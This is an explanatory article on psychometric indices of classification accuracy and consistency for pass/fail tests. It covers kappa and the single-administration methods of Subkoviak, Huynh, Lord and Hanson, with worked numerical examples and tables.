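# Classification accuracy and consistency indices for pass/fail decisions

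## What does it mean for a pass/fail decision to be accurate or consistent?

A pass/fail test sorts people by comparing each person's score with a pass mark. Licensing exams for doctors and drivers work this way, as do many school tests. Scores depend partly on luck. An exam may happen to include the topics a candidate revised, or a guess may be right, so any test will fail some people who know enough and pass some who don't. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure knowledge and ability, has two standard measures of how well a test sorts people. Classification accuracy is the probability that the decision based on a person's score matches the decision their true standing would give. Classification consistency is the probability that two equivalent tests, taken independently, would give the same decision. AI developers face a similar problem when they use an evaluation to decide whether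 a model has reached a capability threshold.

### Scores, cutoffs and reliability

The observed score is the score a person actually got, such as 7 right out of 10. The cut score is the lowest passing score.

A person's true score is the average score they would get over an endless series of equivalent tests if they never learned anything, got tired or remembered earlier questions. Their observed scores would still vary from test to test. For convenience, we write the true score as a proportion, so someone with a true score of 0.6 would get 60% of such questions right in the long run.

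Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat a true score as something testers define rather than observe, and they set aside the "platonic" reading, in which it is the truth about what a person knows. A decision is accurate if it agrees with the person's true score, meaning their long-run average on the same kind of test. If every version of a maths test is wordy, a weak reader who is good at maths will have a low true score, and failing that person counts as an accurate decision. Whether this kind of test measures the right thing is a separate question, which psychometricians call validity.

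The true cutoff is the point on the true-score scale that matches the cut score. For a test with ten questions and a cut score of 7, the obvious true cutoff is 0.7. Testers normally make the two match, though Lee and Harris note that the theory does not require it.

A parallel form is a second test with different questions and the same statistical properties, taken independently of the original. The tester partly decides what counts as equivalent. A replacement test might differ only in its questions, or the tester might also want the decision to stay the same on another day or with another marker. Lee and Harris say that no choice is always correct and that it should depend on how people will use the scores. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was allowed to vary.

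The last term is reliability, which *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) describes without statistics as the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, editions of the test and raters. Statistically, reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores (their average squared distance from the mean) that is due to differences in true scores. A reliability of 1 means that people's observed scores differ only because their true scores differ, and a reliability of 0 means that they differ only by luck. This definition doesn't involve a cut score, so pass/fail decisions need separate indices.

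### One person, ten questions

Suppose a test has ten questions drawn at random from a large pool, with a cut score of 7 and a true cutoff of 0.7. Someone with a true score of 0.6 should fail. They have a 0.6 chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, so their chances of getting exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 right are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006. Their chance of passing is the sum of these, 0.382. The decision is accurate only if they fail, so their classification accuracy is 1 − 0.382 = 0.618.

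For consistency, the same person sits a parallel form. Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000), in *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories*, assume that once the true score is fixed, luck on one form has no bearing on luck on the other. The probabilities therefore multiply. The two decisions agree if the person passes both times or fails both times:

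consistency = 0.382² + 0.618² = 0.528

Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, so for this person the test is barely more repeatable than a coin.

Someone with a true score of 0.8 passes with probability 0.879. Passing is the right decision for them, so their accuracy is also 0.879. Their consistency is 0.879² + 0.121² = 0.787.

These are conditional indices, meaning they describe accuracy or consistency for people at one true score. On a pass/fail test, if a person's accuracy is *a*, their consistency is *a*² + (1 − *a*)², because passing twice and failing twice both count as consistent, while only the right decision counts as accurate. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, shows that accuracy is higher than consistency whenever accuracy is above one half, and lower whenever it is below.

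Accuracy can be lower than consistency for an individual test taker. Someone with a true score of 0.69, just below the cutoff, passes this test with probability 0.623, so the decision is wrong more often than it is right. Their accuracy is 0.377 and their consistency is 0.530. Accuracy falls below consistency only in a narrow band of true scores near the cutoff, at least when the cut score and the true cutoff match, so published accuracy figures for pass/fail tests are usually higher than the consistency figures.

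### A group, and its two tables

Testers usually report one figure per index for a whole group, which they get by averaging the conditional index over everyone in the group. This average is the probability for a person picked at random from the group. If half the group has a true score of 0.6 and half has 0.8, accuracy is (0.618 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.748 and consistency is (0.528 + 0.787) / 2 = 0.658.

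The same figures come from two small tables. The accuracy table cross-tabulates true standing with the observed decision, and each entry is a share of the whole group.

| True standing | Observed failure | Observed pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the true cutoff | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.500 |
| At or above the true cutoff | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.369 | 0.631 | 1.000 |

Accuracy is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, 0.748 before rounding. The other two entries are the errors. A false pass is an observed pass by someone whose true score is below the true cutoff, and false passes make up 0.191 of all examinees. A false failure is an observed failure by someone whose true score is at or above the true cutoff, and false failures make up 0.060. Psychometricians usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

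An error rate depends on the group it is a share of, so it is worth checking which group a quoted rate uses. In the same table, false passes are 0.191 of everyone who sat the test, 0.382 of the people who should have failed, and 0.303 of the people who passed. A licensing board that wants to know what proportion of its licence holders fall short needs the last figure.

Every error also counts equally in the table, however far the person is from the cutoff. Passing someone with a true score of 0.69 counts as much as passing someone with 0.3. Lee and Harris mention a different family of indices, going back to the 1970s, that penalises errors more heavily the further the score is from the cutoff. However, "accuracy" and "consistency" ordinarily refer to the simple counts.

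The table for consistency compares the decision from one test with the decision from a parallel form. It does not include true standing.

| First test | Second test: failure | Second test: pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.369 |
| Pass | 0.171 | 0.460 | 0.631 |
| Total | 0.369 | 0.631 | 1.000 |

Consistency, written *p*, is again the sum along the diagonal, 0.198 + 0.460 = 0.658. This table has to be symmetric because the two forms are interchangeable, so a pass followed by a failure is exactly as likely as a failure followed by a pass. The accuracy table is not symmetric, and in this group it has about three false passes for every false failure, because a ten-question test separates a true score of 0.6 from the passing line less reliably than it separates a true score of 0.8.

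The averages don't show that errors are more likely for some people than for others. Half of this group have an accuracy of 0.618 and half have 0.879, so nobody has the average of 0.748. The averages also depend on the group as well as the test. If nine people in ten had a true score of 0.8, accuracy would rise to 0.853 and consistency to 0.761 with the same questions. Both averages also depend on the cut score.

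### Correcting for chance: kappa

Some of the agreement between two tests would arise even if the decisions had nothing to do with the people taking them. In the half-and-half group the pass rate is 0.631. If an examiner ignored the answers and passed people at random at that rate, twice over, the two decisions would agree with probability

*p*c = 0.631² + 0.369² = 0.534

Kappa, a coefficient that Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

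kappa = (*p* − *p*c) / (1 − *p*c) = (0.658 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.265

A kappa of 0 means the two tests agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. So a consistency of 0.658 is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa is meaningful only for groups, as Lee and colleagues explain in the 2000 paper. For one person with a single true score, chance agreement and consistency both equal the sum of the squared probabilities of passing and failing, so kappa would be zero however good the test is. For the person with a true score of 0.6, both are 0.528.

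Kappa is above zero when people in a group differ in their chances of passing. With two categories, the formula simplifies to the variance of those chances divided by the variance of the pass/fail results. This ratio has the same form as reliability, with decisions in place of scores. In the example, the true scores, counted in questions, have a variance of 1 and the errors have an average variance of 2, so the reliability of the scores is 1/3. Kappa is somewhat lower, at 0.265, because turning a score out of ten into a pass or a failure discards information.

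Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can fall even when consistency rises. In the group where nine in ten people have a true score of 0.8, consistency rises to 0.761, but so many people pass that chance agreement rises to 0.717 and kappa drops to 0.157. Consistency is the better guide to how often a retest would change someone's result, and kappa to how much the test adds beyond knowing the pass rate.

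### Repeating the same mistake

The decisions about a single person can be highly consistent even when most of them are wrong. If the test classifies someone correctly nine times in ten (*a* = 0.9), consistency is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If it classifies someone correctly only one time in ten (*a* = 0.1), consistency is still 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82.

In the ten-question example, the person with a true score of 0.6 has a 0.146 chance of passing both forms. The two decisions would then be consistent but wrong. In the half-and-half group, both decisions are wrong in about an eighth of the consistent pairs.

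The problem gets much worse if the cut score and the true cutoff no longer match. If the examiners lower the pass mark to 5 but the standard they care about stays at 0.7, the person with a true score of 0.6 should fail but now passes with probability 0.834, so a retest would usually repeat the error. Their consistency rises from 0.528 to 0.723, while their accuracy falls from 0.618 to 0.166.

A group's accuracy also can't be calculated from its consistency alone. Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, analysed a real 46-question test with a cut score of 27, which more than 2,800 students took as part of an online undergraduate course. He estimated accuracy at 0.879 and consistency at 0.833. In the ten-question example, the person with a true score of 0.8 happens to have the same accuracy, 0.879, but a consistency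 of only 0.787. The consistencies can differ because a group's average may mix near-certain decisions with decisions that are close to 50/50. For a given average accuracy, consistency is higher when accuracy varies more from person to person.

Lathrop describes accuracy as closely related to the validity of a classification and consistency as closely related to its reliability. That seems a fair shorthand, as long as "valid" means faithful to the true score on this kind of test.

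### Why anyone needs a model

Consistency can be measured directly by giving everyone two forms of the test and counting how many people get the same result on both. Lee and Harris list several advantages of this approach, chiefly that it needs few statistical assumptions. But testing programmes rarely use it, because it doubles the testing time and requires a second form. It also depends on people neither learning nor tiring between the two sittings.

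An easier substitute is to split one long test in half. In *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025) split an 80-question multiple-choice test into two 40-question forms, matched on content and difficulty. They drew a random sample of 3,000 examinees and set a cut that about 30% of people passed, which was 29 right on one form and 27 on the slightly harder one. The two forms gave the same decision for 87.0% of the sample. Chance agreement would be about 58%, so kappa is roughly 0.69. They did the same with a pair of 31-question forms covering three content areas, with about half of people passing. Those forms agreed for 76.7% of people, for a kappa of about 0.53.

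These are real counts, but they only reflect differences in the choice of questions. Each person answered both halves in one session, so their mood, motivation and tiredness were the same for both. A retest on another day would probably agree less often. The counts also describe a 40-question test rather than the 80-question test people sat.

Accuracy cannot be counted directly, even in principle, because it requires a table of observed against true classifications. Lee and colleagues give no directly counted figure for it, since two real sittings provide only observed classifications. More sittings would narrow down each person's true score but never determine it exactly.

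Estimating accuracy therefore always requires a model, and in practice estimating consistency nearly always does too. The ten-question example was easy because it stipulated what a model has to supply: how observed scores scatter around a given true score, where the true cutoff lies, and how many people have each true score. A real testing programme chooses its cutoff, but it has to infer the other two from one set of answers per person.

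## How can one sitting show what a second sitting would decide?

In the early 1970s, some schools tried individualised instruction, in which each pupil took a short test at the end of a unit and then either moved on or got more teaching. The usual measure of reliability suited these tests badly because it depends on differences between pupils' scores, and after good teaching most pupils score near the top. A test could have a reliability close to zero even though a second form of it would lead to the same decision for nearly every pupil.

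In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, presented in 1972, Hambleton and Novick suggested counting how many people get the same decision on two parallel forms. Carver had earlier proposed comparing the percentage of people who pass each form, but those percentages can match even when many people get different decisions. If 60% pass each form, as few as 20% could pass both, and the other 80% would then pass one form and fail the other.

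In 1974 Swaminathan, Hambleton and Algina recommended using kappa to allow for chance agreement. Schaefer (1983), in *A Comparison of Reliability Estimates from Single and Double Administrations*, treats kappa from two sittings as the standard for judging estimates from one.

Few testing programmes can meet that standard. Spray and Welch (1987), in *Effects of Item Difficulty Heterogeneity on the Estimation of True-Score*, explain why the American testing company ACT rejected retesting for its proficiency exams, in subjects such as nursing. Retesting was costly, and candidates might learn between sittings. ACT also ran so many different exams that retesting people on one would provide little information about the others.

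### Subkoviak's method

In 1976 the psychometrician Subkoviak published a way to estimate consistency from a single sitting. If we knew a person's true score, we could calculate their chance of passing a second form, as in the ten-question example. Subkoviak estimated the true score from the person's result and then did the same calculation. He assumed that a person's scores on the two forms are independent and that both follow the binomial distribution, which applies when someone has the same chance of answering every question correctly.

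The obvious estimate of a true score is the proportion of questions the person got right. Subkoviak allowed this, but he thought a different estimate would probably work better on tests of fewer than about 40 questions. It pulls each person's result towards the group's mean:

estimated true score = *r* × (own proportion right) + (1 − *r*) × (group's mean proportion right)

Here *r* is the reliability of the test. Subkoviak used a version called KR-21 (Kuder-Richardson formula 21), which needs only the number of questions *n*, the mean score *M* and the variance of the scores *s*²:

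KR-21 = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × [1 − *M*(*n* − *M*) / (*n* *s*²)]

If everyone had the same true score, luck alone would produce a variance of *M*(*n* − *M*)/*n*. KR-21 attributes any variance above that to differences in true score.

Suppose a large group takes a ten-question test with a cut score of 7. Their scores have a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 4.95, which gives a reliability of 0.60. Someone who got 8 right has an estimated true score of 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.74.

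The pull occurs because high scorers tend to have had good luck and low scorers bad luck. Hambleton and Novick give an example with a passing standard of 0.65. Before a unit of teaching, the class averages 0.4 and one pupil scores 0.7. That score is probably too high, and the pupil may well belong below the standard. After the teaching, the class averages 0.8 and a pupil scores 0.6. The best estimate for that pupil could be above the standard.

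Hambleton and Novick wanted to use such estimates to decide who moves on, so two pupils with the same score could get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Subkoviak's method avoids this problem because it uses the estimates only to work out how repeatable the decisions are, without changing anyone's result.

With a true score of 0.74, the binomial chance of getting 7 or more right is 0.752, and the chance that two sittings give the same decision is 0.752² + 0.248² = 0.627. Without the adjustment toward the group mean, the estimated true score would be 0.8 and the chance of the same decision would be 0.787. Subkoviak repeated the calculation for each person and averaged the results.

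The table does this for the whole group. The shares in the second column come from Huynh's model of the group, also proposed in 1976 and discussed below.

| Score | Share of group | Estimated true score | Chance of passing | Consistency | Consistency without the pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 0.107 | 0.44 or lower | 0.091 or lower | 0.883 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.50 | 0.172 | 0.715 | 0.896 |
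| 5 | 0.121 | 0.56 | 0.288 | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| 6 | 0.149 | 0.62 | 0.434 | 0.509 | 0.528 |
| 7 | 0.165 | 0.68 | 0.596 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| 8 | 0.161 | 0.74 | 0.752 | 0.627 | 0.787 |
| 9 | 0.133 | 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.86 | 0.960 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Whole group | 1.000 | | | 0.666 | 0.772 |

A candidate who has just passed might instead want to know whether they would pass again. Brennan and Wan (2004), in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, separate this from the usual index. For the person with 8 right, the estimated chance of passing again is 0.752. The 0.627 is the chance that two new sittings would give the same result, pass or fail.

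### Why the pull makes the estimate too low

The two averages in the table differ by more than 0.1, and neither is right. If Huynh's model describes this group exactly, the group's true consistency is 0.719.

The pulled estimates are too close together because they leave out the differences between people with the same score. For everyone who got 8 right, the best single guess is 0.74, but their real true scores vary, with some nearer 0.6 and others nearer 0.9. Across the whole group, the real true scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 0.172, while the pulled estimates have one of only 0.133.

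The mean here is just below the cutoff, so bunching people around the mean puts too many of them where the chance of passing is close to 50%. That lowers the average consistency.

The raw proportions have the opposite problem. They are too spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.222, because they contain luck as well as real differences. Someone with 10 out of 10 gets an estimated true score of 1, as if they could never get a question wrong. Too few people end up near the cutoff, and the average comes out too high.

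In this example the two errors almost cancel, and the mean of 0.666 and 0.772 is 0.719. Averaging won't always work, though. If the cut score were 9, the correct figure would be 0.789, the pulled estimates would give 0.785 and the raw proportions 0.815, so the average would be less accurate than the pulled estimates alone.

### Tests of Subkoviak's method

Algina and Noe tested the method in 1978 on simulated answers to tests of 5, 10 and 20 questions. They knew the correct consistency because the true scores in a simulation are set by the researcher. Spray and Welch report that the pulled estimates had less bias than the raw proportions, especially when the cut score was close to the group's mean. For those cut scores, the pulled estimates were still too low and the raw proportions were too high. Algina and Noe suggested averaging the two.

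Each of their simulated examinees had the same chance of getting every question right, as Subkoviak assumed. Real questions vary in difficulty, so Spray and Welch looked at an ACT exam taken by 509 people. They estimated each person's chance of getting each question right and compared the resulting consistency with the estimate from Subkoviak's method. They calculated the pull with KR-20, a version of the reliability formula that allows for differences in difficulty.

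On a set of 52 questions that sorted people into three categories, the question-by-question method gave a consistency of 0.660, raw proportions gave 0.670, and pulled estimates gave 0.597. On a set of 8 questions with one cut score, the figures were closer, at 0.805, 0.790 and 0.777 respectively. The question-by-question figures may also be a little too high, because they are estimates based on people's observed scores on the rest of the exam, which still contain some luck.

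Spray and Welch then ran their own simulation, with 100 examinees and 20 questions chosen to vary widely in difficulty. The weakest of the original examinees had an estimated 0.15 chance of answering one of these questions correctly and a 0.89 chance on another. The pulled estimates were too low at every cut score from 9 to 19. Their bias was largest near the mean, where it was more than twice what Algina and Noe had found. The raw proportions were too high near the mean, but by less than in the earlier study.

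Both changes occur because a person's total is more predictable than the binomial distribution implies when questions vary in difficulty. On a ten-question test with a cut score of 7, someone with a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly has a consistency of 0.528. If the chance is instead 0.9 on five questions and 0.3 on the other five, the average is still 0.6, but the consistency is 0.555. This rise in the correct figure increases the error of an estimate that was already too low and reduces the error of one that was too high.

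Spray and Welch concluded that uneven difficulty does little harm. They recommended the pulled estimates as a usually safe lower bound, and they thought averaging made sense too. The bound applies only to the consistency the model describes, in which nothing about the person changes between sittings.

The effect of differences in question difficulty also depends on how testers would build the second form. If they draw its questions at random from a large pool, the binomial distribution is correct for each person even when the questions differ in difficulty, because a hard question on one form need not be matched by a hard question on the other. Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, notes that the question-by-question approach implies parallel forms whose questions have identical statistical properties. Consistency should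 be somewhat higher when an exam board carefully matches its forms than when it draws questions at random.

### Huynh's model of the whole group

Huynh's method starts with the group. It keeps the binomial distribution for luck, but it assumes that true scores follow a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, can place the peak almost anywhere and make it broad or narrow. The mean score and KR-21 (again written *r*) are enough to find both parameters:

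*a* = *M*(1/*r* − 1)

*b* = (*n* − *M*)(1/*r* − 1)

For the group in the table, *a* is 4.33 and *b* is 2.33. The next step is to take every possible true score, work out the chance of two matching decisions, and weight it by how common that true score is:

*p* = ∫ [*P*(*t*)² + (1 − *P*(*t*))²] *f*(*t*) d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the chance of passing with true score *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the height of the beta curve at *t*. This gives the 0.719 used above. The model's pass rate is 0.535, so chance agreement is 0.502 and kappa is 0.434.

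Huynh's method gives true scores their full spread, so it avoids the bunching in Subkoviak's estimates, but it has to assume a shape for the group's true-score distribution. Brennan and Wan draw the same contrast, noting that Subkoviak estimated consistency one examinee at a time and assumed nothing about how true scores are distributed.

In *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, Wilcox uses real data to show that the assumed model sometimes fits poorly, and that a poor fit can seriously distort the reliability estimate. He also found that the calculation can return impossible parameters. For instance, if a ten-question test has a mean score of 6.5 and a variance below 2.275, KR-21 is negative. This makes *a* and *b* negative, but a beta distribution needs both to be positive. Small classes with very similar scores are most likely to have this problem. Later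 researchers made the curve more flexible by giving it four parameters.

Huynh (1978), in *Reliability of Multiple Classifications*, found that under the model, kappa rises with the length and reliability of the test. As the cut score moves from low to high, kappa first rises and then falls. In the example, moving the cut score from 7 to 9 lowers kappa from 0.434 to 0.362 but raises consistency from 0.719 to 0.789, because most people now fail both times.

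### A shortcut with the normal curve

Huynh's calculation was laborious by hand. In 1980, Peng and Subkoviak proposed a simpler approximation. It treats the scores on two forms as bell-shaped distributions whose correlation equals the test's reliability. The result then depends only on the reliability and on how many standard deviations the cut score is from the mean.

Because scores are whole numbers, the dividing line for a cut score of 7 goes at 6.5, halfway between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one. In the example that is exactly the mean, and the calculation becomes very short:

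*p* = 1/2 + arcsin(0.60)/π = 0.705

Kappa is 0.410. Both figures are slightly below those from Huynh's full model. Subkoviak published tables in 1988 that let a teacher look up consistency and kappa from the two numbers for a test.

Brennan and Wan warn that the bell-shaped assumption is usually very implausible. On a short test that most people find easy, scores pile up at the top of the scale. The approximation does well in this example partly because the cut score is near the middle of the group's scores.

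### A comparison with real retests

Simulations can't show whether people behave as the models assume. Schaefer had data from 325 students who answered the same multiplication and division questions on two occasions. She varied the test length, cut score, sample size and student ability.

Huynh's estimate of kappa was generally a little higher than the kappa from the two sittings, except on tests that mixed questions from different levels of the curriculum. His estimate also varied less from sample to sample. For a single class of 25 pupils, a slightly biased estimate might be more useful than a direct count.

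We should expect Huynh's model to overestimate the agreement between sittings somewhat, because it leaves out any change in the pupils from one sitting to the next. Using the same questions twice complicates the comparison, because pupils who remember their answers may repeat them, which raises the actual agreement.

Schaefer also found that Subkoviak's figure was always much higher than the two-sitting kappa. This gap is little evidence about whether Subkoviak's method works, because his figure, unlike kappa, has no correction for chance, so the two would differ even if both were perfectly accurate. In the ten-question group, the two figures are 0.719 and 0.434 for the same pair of tests.

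### Why Subkoviak's method stops at consistency

Under Huynh's model, about a third of the people who got 8 right have true scores below the true cutoff of 0.7, so passing is the wrong decision for them. If we used Subkoviak's estimates for accuracy, we would miss these wrong decisions. The estimated true score for a person with 8 right is 0.74, which is above the cutoff, so we would call passing the right decision for everyone with 8 right and put their accuracy at 0.752.

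Consistency is much less sensitive to this problem. It changes gradually with the true score, so a small error in the estimate makes a small difference, but accuracy jumps at the cutoff. On this test, accuracy is 0.377 for a true score of 0.69 and 0.650 for 0.70, where passing becomes the right decision.

Lee explains that testers typically don't use Subkoviak's method for accuracy because it ignores the overall distribution of true scores, although his own 2005 work showed that accuracy can be calculated without estimating that whole distribution. In *Reliability of test scores and decisions*, Traub and Rowley (1980) had already treated the consistency of decisions and the probability of a wrong decision as separate problems, and called for simple ways to estimate that probability.

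## How are wrong passes and wrong failures counted when no true score is known?

Huynh's model describes the whole group, so unlike Subkoviak's method it can also count wrong decisions. To count false passes, we add up the chance of passing at each true score below the true cutoff, weighted by how common that score is. For false failures, we add up the chance of failing at each true score at or above the cutoff, weighted the same way. Each result is a share of the group and doesn't identify which people were misclassified.

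Wilcox (1977), in *Estimating the Likelihood of False-Positive and False-Negative Decisions in Mastery Testing*, noted that nobody had investigated how to estimate these shares. He described two ways and tested them by simulation. The models he needed already existed, mostly thanks to Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service.

### Lord's model

Psychometricians call Lord's theory a strong true-score model. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Strong True-Score Model for Polytomous Items* that "strong" refers to the assumptions. A strong model specifies how true scores are distributed and how luck affects observed scores, neither of which follows from defining a true score as a long-run average. With both specified, we can calculate how often any true score occurs together with any observed score.

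In 1962 Keats and Lord combined a beta distribution of true scores from 0 to 1 with binomial measurement error, as Huynh later did. Lord then added two parameters to the beta distribution, a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The lower limit might help on multiple-choice tests, because someone who knows nothing and guesses among four options has a true score of 0.25. Few people should be far below that, but a beta distribution that starts at 0 always puts some people there.

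In *True-Score Theory*, Lord (1964) tested the new model, a four-parameter curve with binomial error, against real scores. It fitted most score distributions, except those with more than 100,000 examinees. With that many people, a statistical test can detect even a trivial misfit.

He also tried something closer to our problem, using only the separate score distributions of two tests to predict how many people would get each pair of scores. The predictions for six pairs of tests looked good to the eye, but for five pairs they differed statistically significantly from the actual counts. The differences followed a simple pattern, so he modified the model. *A Strong True-Score Theory, with Applications* (Lord, 1965) reports good results from the same kind of check.

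### The three versions that Hanson and Brennan compared

In 1990 Hanson and Brennan used three strong true-score models to estimate consistency and the two error rates.

| Model | True scores | Luck | Information it uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-parameter beta binomial | Beta curve from 0 to 1 | Binomial | Mean and variance of the scores |
| Four-parameter beta binomial | Beta curve from *l* to *u* | Binomial | First four moments of the scores |
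| Four-parameter beta compound binomial | Beta curve from *l* to *u* | Lord's approximation to the compound binomial | First four moments and the reliability |

The moments of a set of scores are averages of their powers. The first four determine the mean, the spread, how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are.

The compound binomial distribution describes the number of right answers when a person's chance of success differs from question to question. Using it exactly would require every one of those chances. Lord's approximation needs only one extra number, *k*, for the whole test. If B(*x*; *n*, *t*) is the binomial chance of *x* right answers out of *n*, the chance of a score of *x* for someone with true score *t* is

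Pr(*x* | *t*) = B(*x*; *n*, *t*) − *k* *t*(1 − *t*) [B(*x*; *n* − 2, *t*) − 2B(*x* − 1; *n* − 2, *t*) + B(*x* − 2; *n* − 2, *t*)]

The second term moves some probability from the extremes of the person's score range towards the middle, which lowers the variance from *n* *t*(1 − *t*) to (*n* − 2*k*) *t*(1 − *t*).

In the earlier ten-question example, someone has a 0.9 chance of answering each of five questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of the other five. Few real tests have questions this uneven. The person's actual chance of passing is 0.334, while the binomial gives 0.382. Choosing *k* to match the variance of their scores gives *k* = 1.875 and a passing chance of 0.351, so the approximation removes about two-thirds of the error.

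For a real test, Lord chose *k* so that the average error variance agrees with an estimate of reliability. If *r* is the reliability, *M* the mean score and *s*² the variance,

*k* = *n*[(*n* − 1)*r* *s*² − *n* *s*² + *M*(*n* − *M*)] / (2[*M*(*n* − *M*) − *r* *s*²])

Using KR-21 as the reliability always gives *k* = 0, which is the binomial model. KR-20 is higher than KR-21 when the questions differ in difficulty, so it then gives a positive *k*.

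The approximation can produce negative probabilities for some scores. Lord considered them negligible for true scores between 0.01 and 0.99.

### From one set of scores to the error rates

*Method of Moments Estimates for the Four-Parameter Beta Compound Binomial Model* (Hanson, 1991) gives the full calculation. A test with four questions and a cut score of 3 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a fifth of a large group gets each score from 0 to 4, and that chance error in the scores is binomial, so *k* = 0.

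The calculation starts with the factorial moments of the observed scores. These are the averages of *x*, *x*(*x* − 1), *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) and *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). For this group they are 2, 4, 6 and 4.8.

They are useful because they separate luck from true scores. The quantity *x*(*x* − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of questions that a person got right. Someone with true score *t* gets both questions in a pair right with probability *t*², and the test has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Dividing 4 by 12 therefore gives the group's average value of *t*², even though we don't know anyone's *t*. The same reasoning works for sets of three and four questions. If *F*ᵢ is the *i*th factorial moment, the *i*th moment of the true scores is

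*m*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ / [*n*(*n* − 1) … (*n* − *i* + 1)]

This gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. With a positive *k*, the first moment is still *F*₁/*n*, and each later one also depends on the moment before it:

*m*ᵢ = [*F*ᵢ / ((*n* − 2) … (*n* − *i* + 1)) + *k* *i*(*i* − 1) *m*ᵢ₋₁] / [*n*(*n* − 1) + *k* *i*(*i* − 1)]

For *i* = 2, the product under *F*ᵢ is simply 1.

Next we need the beta curve with these four moments. They give a true-score variance *v* of 1/12, a skewness *g*₃ of 0 (the distribution is symmetric) and a kurtosis *g*₄, which measures the weight of the tails, of 1.8. Writing *S* for the sum of the curve's two shape parameters *a* and *b*, Hanson uses

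*S* = *a* + *b* = 6(*g*₄ − *g*₃² − 1) / (6 + 3*g*₃² − 2*g*₄)

*ab* = 6*S*²(*S* + 1) / [(*S* + 2)(*S* + 3)*g*₄ − 3(*S* − 6)(*S* + 1)]

Here the sum is 2 and the product is 1, so *a* and *b* are both 1. When they differ, *b* is the larger if the skewness is positive and *a* is the larger if it is negative. The limits follow from the mean and variance:

*l* = *m*₁ − *a*√[*v*(*S* + 1) / *ab*]

*u* = *m*₁ + *b*√[*v*(*S* + 1) / *ab*]

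They equal 0 and 1. A beta curve with *a* = *b* = 1 is flat, so in this group every true score from 0 to 1 is equally common.

With the curve *f*(*t*) in hand, we can calculate the chance of getting *i* on one sitting and *j* on another:

Pr(*i*, *j*) = ∫ Pr(*i* | *t*) Pr(*j* | *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

When luck is binomial, this is easier than it looks, because two sittings of four questions are the same as one sitting of eight, split in half. With a flat curve, each total from 0 to 8 has a probability of 1/9. A total of 7 or 8 means a pass on both halves. A total of 6 means 3 and 3 in 16 of every 28 possible splits, and otherwise one half has only 2. No lower total allows two passes, so

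both sittings a pass = (1/9)(16/28 + 1 + 1) = 0.2857

The pass rate is 0.4, so 0.1143 of the group pass and then fail, and the same number fail and then pass. That leaves 0.4857 who fail twice, and consistency is

*p* = 0.4857 + 0.2857 = 0.771

Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which makes kappa 0.524.

For the error rates, let *P*(*t*) be the chance of passing with true score *t*, and *q* the true cutoff. Then

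false passes = ∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, from *l* to *q*

false failures = ∫ [1 − *P*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*, from *q* to *u*

On the four-question test, *P*(*t*) is 4*t*³ − 3*t*⁴. With the flat curve and a true cutoff of *q*, the proportion of false passes is *q*⁴ − 0.6*q*⁵. If *q* is 0.75, which matches 3 right out of 4, false passes make up 0.174 of the group and false failures 0.024. Accuracy is the remaining 0.802.

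Three formulas in Hanson's report appear to contain errors that would affect any program based on them. Equation 3, the formula for luck when questions differ in difficulty, appears to have a plus sign before *k*. It should be a minus, as in Equation 37, because uneven difficulty makes a person's scores vary less than the binomial predicts, and a plus would make them vary more. The definition of the factorial moments appears to count upwards, starting with *x*(*x* + 1), instead of downwards. In the example, that would make the average of *t*² 0.667, which is impossible when the average of *t* is 0.5. Equation 55, used for false failures, appears to have a 1 where it needs Pr(*X* = *i*), the share of the group with score *i*. The 1 would give the example an impossible false-failure rate of 2.42.

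### Moving the true cutoff

With the true cutoff at 0.75, the example has seven false passes for every false failure, even though the cut score and the true cutoff seem to match. This happens because everyone with a true score between 0.614 and 0.75 is more likely to pass than fail, as were people just below the cutoff on the ten-question test.

Another natural choice for the true cutoff is 0.625, or 2.5 out of 4, halfway between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one. People with true scores between 0.625 and 0.75 should then pass, so failing them counts as an error and passing them no longer does.

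| True cutoff | Share who should pass | False passes | False failures | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.834 | 0.771 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.834 | 0.771 |
| 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.174 | 0.024 | 0.802 | 0.771 |

Consistency stays the same because moving the true cutoff doesn't change anyone's chance of passing.

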